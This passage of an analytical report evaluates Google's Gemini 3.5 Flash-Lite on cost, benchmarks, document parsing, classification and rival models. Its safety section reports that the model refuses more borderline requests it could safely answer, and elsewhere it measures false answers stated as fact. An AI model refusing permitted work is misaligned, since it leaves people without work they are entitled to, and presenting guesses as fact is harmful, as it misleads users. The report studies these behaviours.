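| 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 13 | 32 | 1 |

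Return Signals' sample is too small to support its conclusion that the newer model did worse. Over all three levels, the older model passed 98 of 105 conversations and the newer one passed 95, a difference that could easily be chance. The company had also developed its agent on earlier Flash and Flash-Lite models, which may have favoured the older one.

But the test does show that a customer may gain little. The older model already passed about 93% of these conversations, so the newer one had hardly any room to improve. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, the older model failed more than two thirds of the tasks.

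The newer model was also more expensive for Return Signals. At medium, its catalogue work cost 4.2 cents per successful conversation, compared with 2.2 cents for the older model. It used 24% more tool calls and 31% more tokens per success, so its higher price per token explains only part of the difference. This supports the explanation that the newer model costs more per task partly because it takes more turns.

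### False answers

Return Signals' last column measures one kind of hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. A program compared every product, price and link in the agent's results with what its tools had returned, and counted each unsupported claim as an error. The newer model made two errors over the three levels and the older one made eight. Six of those eight were at the high level, so this is weak evidence of a general improvement.

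Artificial Analysis tests hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions. The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On most of the others, the model admitted that it did not know. A high rate therefore means that a model guesses when it does not know the answer, even if it knows a great deal.

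Artificial Analysis gave no hallucination rate in its launch report on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it has published rates for related models. Gemini 3 Pro, from which both Flash-Lite models descend, had a rate of 88%. Artificial Analysis (2025) measured 91% for Gemini 3 Flash, although that model also gave the most correct answers of any tested at the time. By May, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a lower rate, 61%, for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

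Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 91%, it gives about 36 false answers and declines the other four questions. At 61%, it gives about 24 false answers and declines 16. Flash-Lite may not share this improvement, because Google based it on 3.1 Flash-Lite rather than 3.5 Flash.

The model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite includes neither of the factual tests that Google reported for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of facts from memory, 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 43.3%, compared with 28.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the FACTS suite, which also tests whether answers stick to the sources provided, it scored 40.6%, compared with 50.4% for 2.5 Flash. Customers whom Google has moved from 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite therefore have reason to check how faithfully the new model reports the contents of their documents.

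### Content safety and refusals

Google DeepMind compared the two Flash-Lite models on automated safety tests during development. The figures are changes in percentage points from 3.1 Flash-Lite to 3.5 Flash-Lite.

| Test | Change | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violations in text | −8.14 | Better |
| Policy violations in several languages | −0.92 | Better |
| Policy violations in response to images | 0 | Same |
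| Tone of refusals | +3.04 | Better |
| Unjustified refusals | +5.32 | Worse |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite breaks Google's content rules less often than 3.1 Flash-Lite but refuses more requests that it could safely answer. Google DeepMind calls the increase in refusals slight and says the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics. But the increase is large compared with the changes in Google's other recent models. Unjustified refusals rose by 0.8 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 0.25 points with Gemini 3.6 Flash, each compared with its predecessor.

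Google DeepMind publishes only the changes in these rates. Because a rate cannot fall below zero, the older model must have broken the rules in at least 8.14% of the text tests, and the new model must wrongly refuse at least 5.32% of the borderline requests in Google's test. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such requests. If 1% of a million messages were similarly borderline, the increase would mean about 530 additional refusals.

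An unnecessary refusal is an annoyance in a chatbot, but it can leave a gap in the data in an automated job, such as sorting complaints about abuse or extracting details from medical notes. Developers in these fields therefore have good reason to count refusals separately when they compare the models.

Google DeepMind reviewed the answers flagged by the automated tests by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly either false alarms or not egregious. Specialist teams from outside the development group also tried to provoke harmful answers. They found that the new model did at least as well as 3.1 Flash-Lite on content safety and met the thresholds for child safety.

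### Critical capability levels

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without further safeguards. They cover areas such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite unlikely to reach any of them, but it bases this on tests of a different model. Its argument has two premises:

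1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind tested directly, did not reach any critical capability level.
2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance in the relevant areas compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google DeepMind says it chose 3.1 Pro because it was the most generally capable model when the model card came out. That is doubtful, because Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on the same day as Flash-Lite, beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in 3.6 Flash's own card. But the argument only requires 3.1 Pro to be at least as capable as Flash-Lite in the areas that matter.

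The second premise mostly fits the published scores. Flash-Lite is well behind 3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench (54.0% against 73.8%) and Humanity's Last Exam (18.0% against 44.4%). These are the most relevant available results because cyberattacks require command-line skill and weapons development requires scientific knowledge.

The exceptions include SWE-Bench Pro, where 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro tie at 54.2%, and GDPval-AA, where Flash-Lite's rating of 1140 is well above 3.1 Pro's 965. On MLE-Bench, Flash-Lite is only 3.4 points behind. In March, Google DeepMind described 3.1 Flash-Lite as less capable than 3.1 Pro, without qualification. For the new model, it makes the narrower claim about the areas in the framework, and the card contains no Flash-Lite scores from tests of those areas.

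The inference needs the most support on cyberattacks. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached Google's alert threshold for cyber abilities, so Google DeepMind ran additional tests on Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Both stayed below the critical level. No such tests appear in the Flash-Lite model card.

Those results support Google DeepMind's conclusion about Flash-Lite better than the comparison with 3.1 Pro does. Gemini 3.6 Flash outperforms Flash-Lite on every benchmark that the two cards share, including by 24 points on Terminal-Bench, and it was still below the critical level for cyber when tested directly. The conclusion is therefore probably right, although a direct test of Flash-Lite would be stronger evidence.

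### Moving software from 3.1 Flash-Lite

Some programs written for 3.1 Flash-Lite will behave differently or stop working on the new model. The easiest change to miss is that the new model ignores custom temperature values. It also ignores top-K, which limits the choice of each token to a fixed number of candidates, and top-P, which limits it to the most likely candidates that together reach a given probability.

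The API reports no error, so a program that used a low temperature to get consistent answers will keep running, but its answers may vary more. Google already advised against changing these settings on earlier Gemini 3 models. Requests that include them will fail in future generations, so developers should remove them now.

Other changes cause immediate errors. Google Cloud rejects custom frequency and presence penalties, which discourage a model from repeating itself. Requests that supply the opening words of the reply also fail. A translation program, for example, might previously have begun the reply with "Translation:" so that the model would go straight to the translated text. The developer now has to ask for that format in the instructions.

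The new model also has a built-in computer use tool. The developer's program sends a picture of the screen, the model replies with an action such as clicking or typing, and the program carries it out and sends a new picture. This lets an agent work with software that has no API, but the customer pays for each picture as input. Going by its OSWorld-Verified score, the model would still fail about one task in four, so a program that lets it send payments or delete files should ask a person to confirm those actions first.

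## High-volume uses

In high-volume work, a program sends a model large numbers of similar requests, for example to read a million receipts or every message that reaches a customer service desk. Google recommends Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for this work. Independent tests suggest that Flash-Lite models are good value for sorting and translating text, but results are less favourable for complicated documents. A customer's savings depend largely on how much it costs to find the model's mistakes.

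### Kinds of high-volume work

High-volume jobs differ in how long the customer can wait and in how much harm one bad result does.

| Kind | Examples | Main requirement | Suitable thinking level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-sensitive | Search answers, chat, screening comments before they appear | Short wait | Minimal |
| Delay-tolerant | Extracting data from an archive, translating a catalogue overnight | Low price per correct result | Minimal or low, higher for difficult documents |
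| Subagent work | Searching, coding or running tools for a stronger model | Reliable tool use | Medium or high |

A single company may have all three uses. An online shop could translate its catalogue overnight at the half-price batch rate, answer customers' questions immediately, and use subagents to compare suppliers.

Subagents need consistent speed as well as reliable tool use. A lead agent that divides a job among ten subagents usually has to wait for the slowest one. If each subagent has a 5% chance of a long delay, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them holds up the job.

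### Google's intended uses

Google DeepMind lists translation, classification, document processing, search, coding, video reasoning and agentic workflows as uses for the model. Classification means choosing a label from a fixed list, for example marking a message as a complaint or an order. Google's developer guide adds structured extraction, in which the model returns facts from a document in a format other software can read, usually JSON. The launch post adds agentic search, in which a model runs a search and uses the results to choose what to look up next.

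The thinking levels in the table above largely follow Google Cloud's advice. For documents, Google advises developers to try both the minimal and high levels, depending on how complex the documents are. Developers may therefore need to sort documents by complexity before choosing a level.

Google published four main demonstrations with the launch:

- The model extracts product features from a large e-commerce dataset and summarises them.
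- It translates and summarises receipts from images.
- It generates 25 web design concepts under the direction of Gemini 3.6 Flash.
- It builds a game by generating several options and improving them.

The web design demonstration shows why a developer might use a cheap subagent. If each concept takes 5,000 output tokens, writing all 25 would cost about $0.31 on Flash-Lite and $0.94 on Gemini 3.6 Flash at its launch price. Flash-Lite would need about six minutes to write them one after another, or 14 seconds if 25 copies worked in parallel.

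Occasional failures also matter little in this task, because a designer needs only one good concept. They matter more when every part of a job must be correct. If a job has ten parts and a subagent completes each one correctly 95% of the time, only about 60% of the jobs succeed. Google's demonstrations show what the model can do, but Google gives no error rates for them.

### From translation to agents

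Google presented the Flash-Lite tier differently in March. In its launch post for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google DeepMind gave translation and content moderation as the main examples of low-cost, high-volume work, and also mentioned more complex uses such as generating dashboards and simulations.

By July, Google's descriptions focused mainly on agents. Google DeepMind now describes 3.5 Flash-Lite as best for "low-latency and high throughput agentic tasks", and the launch post does not mention moderation. The model card still lists translation and classification.

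The change matches the benchmark results, in which the new model improved most on multi-step work. Customers with simple jobs benefit less from that improvement but still pay the higher token price.

### Customers and deployment

Most of the published customer figures concern Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In March, Google named Latitude, Cartwheel and Whering as early users. *Google Launches Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Its Fastest and Cheapest AI Model Yet* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Whering had tagged items with 100% consistency. Another early tester reported responses in under ten seconds and about 97% compliance with a required output format.

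These testimonials come from customers working with Google and don't include sample sizes or test methods. They also don't measure accuracy. A model that labels every blue coat "black" is consistent but wrong, and a correctly formatted record can contain the wrong price. Even if 97% of records were correctly formatted, 30,000 in a million would be unusable, although software can detect these and resubmit them.

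Google said that early customers praised 3.5 Flash-Lite's combination of speed, intelligence and cost efficiency. In the most detailed customer test, Return Signals found that its shopping agent cost almost twice as much per successful conversation on the new model and performed no better.

Google itself may be the model's largest user. The company began adding the model to Google Search at launch and offers it in the Gemini app, both of which need fast responses. This suggests that Google considers the model fast and cheap enough for a very large service. Google does not say in the launch post how many searches use the model, which parts of an answer it writes or how often it is wrong.

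Some software companies also offer the model to their own customers. Box (2026), which stores and manages business documents, lists it in the documentation for its AI features. The page repeats Google's description and gives no usage figures. Vercel's speed measurements come from live requests, which shows that developers are using the model, but not how many or for what.

### Tests on documents

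Google says the new model is more accurate at parsing documents, which means turning a page into text, tables and fields that software can use. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, casts doubt on this. It tested 44 system configurations on 4,317 pages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on charts, forms, insurance filings and dense tables.

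The rankings use default settings, so the new model probably ran with minimal thinking. It might do better at a higher thinking level, but many customers also use the default for large jobs. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells document-parsing software, and their own product came first. That is a reason for caution about the product's lead, but it gives them no obvious motive to favour one Flash-Lite model over the other.

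Doulcet and colleagues designed ParseBench-2's scoring so that a single critical error, such as a changed amount, should lower the score by at least ten points out of 100. Older benchmarks often compare the whole output with the correct text, so one wrong digit hardly lowers the score of a long page. In one example, a parser from another company invented a table of percentages. The output scored 98.6 on an older measure and 58.7 on the new one.

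Another risk with long documents is that a model leaves out records. *ExtractBench* (2026) warns that a system can become cheaper per page as documents get longer while extracting a smaller share of what the customer requested. A customer who saw only the bill could mistake the missing records for efficiency. The cost of Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 1.2 cents per page on short documents to 0.24 cents on long ones.

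Preparing the input can make a cheap model much more useful. *ElectroChemLLM* (2026) describes a system that extracts data from electrochemistry papers by giving a model prepared text and figure summaries instead of whole PDFs. On 121 papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved an F1 score of 0.97 with this system, the best result in the comparison, for about $0.004 per paper. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found, and a perfect score is 1. Sending PDFs directly to a model cost 4 to 20 times as much. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the same text prices as 2.5 Flash, but a customer would still have to test whether it is as accurate.

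A company may not need a model call for each document if the documents have similar layouts. In *Scout* (2026), an agent studies a few sample documents and writes rules for finding the answers in the rest. The system matched the accuracy of an agent that uses a leading model and cost orders of magnitude less.

### Tests on classification and translation

Small models come closest to large ones in classification. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models in September on 18 tasks, such as recognising emotions, misinformation and political positions. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for a task's labels. The table gives the median macro-F1 over the 15 tasks in their main comparison.

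| Model | Median macro-F1 | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 63.2 | $0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.9 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | $6.08 |

Flash-Lite performed almost as well as Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's much larger model, for a tenth of the cost. The charts label the model only "Gemini Flash-Lite", so the version tested may not be 3.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3.7 points higher than Flash-Lite for 44% more money, which makes it a serious alternative while its introductory discount lasts.

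Companies with labelled examples can also train a small classifier for their specific task. On 9 of 17 tasks, such a classifier, trained by other researchers in an earlier study, outperformed the best general model of 2026.

*M-GATE* (2026) gives the previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a mean translation score of 0.71, compared with 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.73 for the best models. Flash-Lite scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 in Spanish (0.90 against 0.87) but lower in German (0.83 against 0.89) and Japanese (0.76 against 0.83). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite may well translate at least as well as its predecessor, but neither Google's model card nor its launch post includes a translation score.

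### Reliability on simple tasks

A model can be accurate on average but still unreliable in ways that matter at high volume. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, all at Google, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They ran each prompt six times, without tools, and grouped the prompts into 136 families of four closely related versions.

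Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last, even at the high thinking level.

| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 68.7% | 83.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct at least once in four attempts | 83.6% | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| Correct on all four attempts | 52.6% | 75.8% | 97.5% |
| Correct on all four attempts at all four versions | 18.6% | 44.7% | 92.4% |

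Flash-Lite scored 58.5% on a single attempt at the low thinking level and 37.9% at minimal, its default. The high level used an average of 3,094 tokens per prompt, which would add about $7,700 to the cost of a million requests.

These percentages understate how well the model does on ordinary work because the researchers kept only prompts that had caused at least one failure among the models they used for calibration. Those models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but not 3.5 Flash-Lite, which may have made the test slightly harder for the older model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 64.7% on a single attempt, close to the newer model's result.

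Flash-Lite completely solved 46.5% of the mathematical and rule-following task families, but only 4.1% of those that tested vision. Reading photographs or scans therefore needs more checking than sorting plain text.

### The argument for cheap models

The Next Web described Google's strategy as a bet that most AI work needs only a quick, affordable model. The argument depends on four premises:

1. Most requests are easy enough for a cheap model.
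2. Customers can identify the difficult requests beforehand or detect the failures afterwards.
3. The cheap model costs less per finished task, not only per token.
4. Any additional mistakes cost less than the customer saves.

The classification and translation results support the premise that those tasks are easy, but they don't establish that most AI work is, because researchers chose the tasks rather than sampling them from companies' actual traffic.

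The third premise holds when Flash-Lite is compared with larger Flash models. In July, the average task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.09 on 3.5 Flash-Lite and $0.50 on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The second and fourth premises are harder to satisfy and depend more on the customer's work than on the model.

Sundar Pichai's estimate that a mix of Flash models could save firms more than $1 billion a year requires all four. The Next Web's report does not give the calculation or state how many firms the figure covers. If companies spend *S* on expensive models, move a share *x* of that work and pay a fraction *r* of the old cost for it, they save

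*S* × *x* × (1 − *r*)

Moving half the work to a model that costs a fifth as much would save $1 billion if the original spending was $2.5 billion. If the cheaper model cost half as much per task, saving the same amount would require original spending of $4 billion. Companies would also have to subtract from their savings the cost of checking results, repeating failed tasks and dealing with errors. The estimate is plausible for a large enough group of customers, but an individual company can't use it to predict its own savings.

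### When to try the cheap model first

A company can send every request to a cheap model, check the answer and pass failures to a stronger model. Let *c* be the cost of the cheap attempt, *k* the cost of checking it, *p* the probability that the cheap model succeeds and *C* the cost of the strong model. The expected cost is

*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

Using the strong model from the start costs *C*. Trying the cheap model first therefore saves money when

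*c* + *k* < *pC*

On the receipts job, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.0008 per receipt and Gemini 3.6 Flash costs $0.0030 at its launch price. If checking is free, Flash-Lite needs to succeed on only 27% of receipts to break even. The following table assumes it succeeds on 90%.

| Method | Cost of checking one receipt | Total for a million receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash only | – | $3,000 |
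| Flash-Lite first, checked by simple software | Almost $0 | $1,100 |
| Flash-Lite first, checked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | $0.0018 | $2,900 |
| Flash-Lite first, checked by a person | $0.10 | $101,100 |

The cheap model is very attractive for reading receipts because simple software can check whether the items add up to the total. Having the stronger model reread each receipt removes nearly all the saving, because it has to process the same input. A person who spends 20 seconds on each receipt costs far more than either model.

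Ibrahim and Zaki tested this approach with Jev, a TypeSafe model that only selects labels and outputs a confidence score for each one. Jev cost $0.027 per 1,000 items. They kept its label when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the other items to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The combination had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much.

At the same threshold, combining Jev with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that cost only twice as much as Jev, was 13% more expensive than using Gemma alone. When two models have similar prices, the one tried first must succeed much more often to pay for itself.

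Delay can also rule out this method. Each failed request takes the combined time of both models and the check between them, which hardly matters for overnight jobs but may be unacceptable in a chat. When speed matters, it may be better to sort requests in advance and send the difficult ones straight to the stronger model.

### Undetected errors

The formula assumes that the check catches every failure and that the strong model then gives the right answer, but neither is certain. According to *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), the best system in its comparison extracted only 61% of documents perfectly.

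A model's stated confidence is a weak sign that its answer is correct. On the median task in Ibrahim and Zaki's study, Flash-Lite reported at least 90% confidence for about half the items, but only 74% of those answers were correct. On one task, judging empathy in support conversations, Jev reported at least 90% confidence for 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were correct, which is hardly better than always choosing the same label.

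Checking an answer by repeating the request also misses some errors. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Flash-Lite was right on all four attempts 52.6% of the time and wrong on all four 16.4% of the time. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, nearly a quarter of its unanimous answers would be wrong.

At high volume, even a low error rate produces many errors. If the model makes an unnoticed mistake on 1% of a million documents, 10,000 wrong records enter the company's database. If it extracts four facts from each document and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 39,000 records contain at least one error.

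Let *u* be the additional share of documents with undetected errors, compared with using the strong model alone, and *L* the average loss from each. The condition becomes

*c* + *k* + *uL* < *pC*

where *p* is now the share of answers that pass the check. For the receipts, with free checking, a 90% pass rate and *u* at 1%, trying Flash-Lite first saves money only if each undetected error costs less than 19 cents. A wrong shop name in a personal spending app might cost less than that. A wrong amount in a tax return or a missed allergy in a medical record would cost far more.

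A company can estimate its error rate from a random sample. Checking 1,000 receipts at 20 seconds each takes an employee about five and a half hours, which costs $100 at $18 an hour. If 10 of the 1,000 records are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. The company can then decide whether the cheap model is accurate enough, but finding the other wrong records in the million would take more than 5,500 hours.

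## Other fast and low-cost models

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much cheaper than the two non-Google models that Google compared it with in July 2026. Prices for small models have fallen sharply since then, and rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta now score higher and cost less. Flash-Lite still generates text faster than most of them, and it accepts audio and video, which many cheap models do not.

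### The rivals Google chose

In the model card, Google DeepMind set Flash-Lite beside OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Output price per million tokens | $2.50 | $4.50 | $5.00 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 54.4% | 39.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.0% | 59.2% | 44.2% |
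| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1140 | 1171 | 907 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 74.0% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| CharXiv Reasoning, no tools | 74.5% | 80.3% | 61.7% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 72.2% | 42.7% | 35.3% |

Flash-Lite beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on every test, at less than a third of the input price and half the output price. GPT-5.4 mini was a closer match. It did better on command-line work and charts, and the two models were level on software repairs. Its 31-point lead on GDPval-AA is small. Under the usual Elo formula, judges would prefer its office documents about 54% of the time.

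GPT-5.4 mini was slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at operating a computer and much worse at finding the right passage in a long text. Its context window is also smaller, at 400,000 tokens, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano*. Customers who need roughly this level of ability can get it from Google for about half the price.

Google's comparison leaves out a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, which costs $0.20 for input and $1.25 for output. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano* recommends nano for classification, data extraction, ranking and simple coding subagents, which are close to the uses Google lists for Flash-Lite. Nano is the more obvious rival on price, although comparing Flash-Lite with GPT-5.4 mini makes sense on ability.

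Despite its low token prices, Flash-Lite also cost more per task than Claude Haiku 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists Haiku with a score of 7 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, at $0.53 and 3.9 minutes per task. Flash-Lite scored 12 and took 1.5 minutes, but cost $0.69.

### Price cuts since July

On 30 July, nine days after Flash-Lite came out, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. Luna had scored 51 on the July version of the Intelligence Index, compared with 36 for Flash-Lite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes it as a model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work that takes text and images.

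Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, noted that Luna had become cheaper than even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and moved one of his demonstration sites from that model to Luna. He also quoted OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs the company's models, which lowered serving costs by 20%. That saving could pay for the 20% price cut to the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra, but only part of Luna's larger cut. Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that customers had become more interested in price and that cheap Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

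Anthropic made a larger price cut in October. *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 costs. Anthropic recommends the model for summarising, classification, live support, subagents and operating desktop programs. The company offers the same discounts as Google, up to 90% for cached input and 50% for batches.

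The next table shows what the earlier job of extracting data from a million receipts would cost at these prices, with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per receipt.

| Model | Standard cost of a million receipts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $440 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $450 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $1,650 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $2,000 |

Real bills would differ somewhat from these figures because each company's tokenizer splits text differently, and thinking tokens would add to them. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 would have to write 1,200 thinking tokens per receipt to cost as much as Flash-Lite does with none.

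For prompts above 100,000 tokens, the price of Haiku 5.5 rises to $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while Flash-Lite's price stays the same. A 200,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token answer costs 6.3 cents on Flash-Lite and 10.3 cents on Haiku 5.5. If the developer can split the material into prompts below the limit, Haiku 5.5 costs about 2 cents.

### Scores and costs in late 2026

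The table below comes from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* around the end of October. Flash-Lite's score and cost there match its results on version 5 of the index, so the other scores should be from that version too. "Low" and "max" are the companies' names for how much a model reasons. The last column is the time from sending a request to receiving a complete 500-token answer.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Output speed (tokens per second) | Time for a 500-token answer |
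|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 12 | $0.69 | 439 | 8.0 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna (low) | 10 | $0.01 | 113 | 6.6 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | $0.15 | 122 | 90.7 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (low) | 19 | $0.04 | 161 | 10.8 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | $0.41 | 234 | 328.8 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | 32 | $0.60 | 176 | 15.3 seconds |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 29 | $0.49 | 121 | 22.0 seconds |
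| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 | 71 | 37.0 seconds |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 27 | $0.13 | 55 | 48.7 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 | $2.23 | 151 | 19.7 seconds |

Flash-Lite had by far the highest output speed in this group, at 439 tokens per second, well above the 350 that Google advertises.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did badly on cost and quality. Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort scored seven points higher for about a seventeenth of the cost, and took less than three seconds longer to produce a 500-token answer. GPT-6 Luna at low effort scored two points lower, but it cost almost nothing per task and finished a 500-token answer sooner because it spent less time thinking first.

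The highest scores come with long waits. At maximum effort, Haiku 5.5 took nearly five and a half minutes to give a 500-token answer, which is too slow for a live chat. The four Chinese models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM and MiMo) all scored more than twice as high as Flash-Lite and cost less per task, but they were slower. Their times are also rougher estimates, because they are based on a fixed 2,000 thinking tokens rather than the number each model actually writes.

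Meta's Muse Ember, released on 9 November, is fast and has a low price. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* gives it a score of 36 at maximum effort on version 5.0.2 of the index, at a cost of $0.14 per task. Its blended price is $0.07 per million tokens, compared with $0.33 for Flash-Lite, assuming 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output.

Muse Ember also generates text quickly. *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes data from Artificial Analysis, lists it at 502 tokens per second. But it takes 4.2 minutes per task, nearly three times as long as Flash-Lite, because it generates far more text. At that speed, it would output about 127,000 tokens per task, more than four times Flash-Lite's 29,000. Flash-Lite may therefore be the better choice for an agent that must finish quickly, provided Flash-Lite can do the task.

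Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, released on 23 November, has a score of 31 and a speed of 249 tokens per second on the same list.

### Standing in its price class

Artificial Analysis compares each closed model with others in a similar price range. At the end of November, it described Flash-Lite as "particularly expensive" for its range and among the least intelligent models in that range.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Median of its price range |
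|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.21 |
| Output price per million tokens | $2.50 | $0.80 |
| Intelligence Index | 12 | 21 |
| Time per task | 1.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 43.8 million | 109 million |

The model's output price is more than three times the median, but its input price is less than one and a half times the median, so the premium is smallest for jobs with short answers. Flash-Lite finishes tasks so quickly partly because its output is shorter.

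The boundaries of the range make Flash-Lite look somewhat worse. Artificial Analysis assigns models to ranges by a different blended price, with three parts input to one part output, and this range runs from $0.15 to $1. Flash-Lite comes to

(3 × 0.30 + 2.50) ÷ 4 = $0.85

which is near the top, so most of the models around it are bound to be cheaper. By the same formula, GPT-5.4 mini comes to $1.69 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to $2.00. Both belong to the next range up. Google could thus present Flash-Lite as cheap beside these two models, while Artificial Analysis could call it expensive among its neighbours, and both were using correct prices.

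The low score is harder to excuse, since a model near the top of a price range ought to score above the median.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so other companies can host it and sell access. Since these hosts all offer the same model, they have to compete on price, speed and reliability. A customer who dislikes one host's terms can switch to another or run the model in-house, and if one host drops the model, others may keep it.

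Google has not published Flash-Lite's parameters, and Artificial Analysis lists only one provider for the model. A customer who objects to a price rise or a retirement date therefore has to switch to another model and test it. Closed models can have several providers (Claude Haiku 4.5 has four), but the developer decides who may offer them.

Some open-weight models were already ahead of Flash-Lite when it came out. In its July tests, Artificial Analysis gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 40 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra 38, compared with 36 for Flash-Lite. On version 5, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Flash-Lite both score 12, but Nemotron costs more than three times as much per task. DeepSeek has since replaced its model with V4.1 Flash, which is 20 points ahead. Open weights allow price competition, but a model that needs many tokens can still be expensive to use.

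A smaller open model can also beat Flash-Lite on a particular task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 24% on the τ³-Banking customer service test, compared with 18% for Flash-Lite. But it scored only 6 on version 5 of the full index. Meta did not offer Muse Glimmer through its own API at release, so the model's price and speed depended on outside hosts.

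Customers of open-weight models must choose a host as well as a model. LLM Stats' *LLM Leaderboard* warns that some hosts run a model at full precision on specialised chips, while others use quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that the chips must fetch for each token, which can nearly double the maximum speed that memory allows, but the rounding can make the answers worse. Two hosts of the same model may therefore give different results, so a company should test the service it plans to buy.

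### Diffusion language models

Flash-Lite writes its answer one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a rough version of a whole block of text and improves many tokens at once over several passes. For example, it might finish a 500-token answer in 25 passes, an average of 20 tokens per pass, whereas a conventional model without speculative decoding would need 500 passes.

Each pass takes more computation because the model works on the whole block. But the chips fetch the parameters only once per pass, so fewer passes save time. The advantage should shrink on a busy machine, where batching already lets many requests share each fetch.

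The best-known examples are the Mercury models from the start-up Inception. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, the company measured 1,009 tokens per second on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and a total response time of 1.7 seconds. In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Flash took 14.4 seconds to respond, and Claude Haiku 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, took 23.4. Microsoft Azure's *Mercury 2* lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and support for tools, so it can also serve as an agent.

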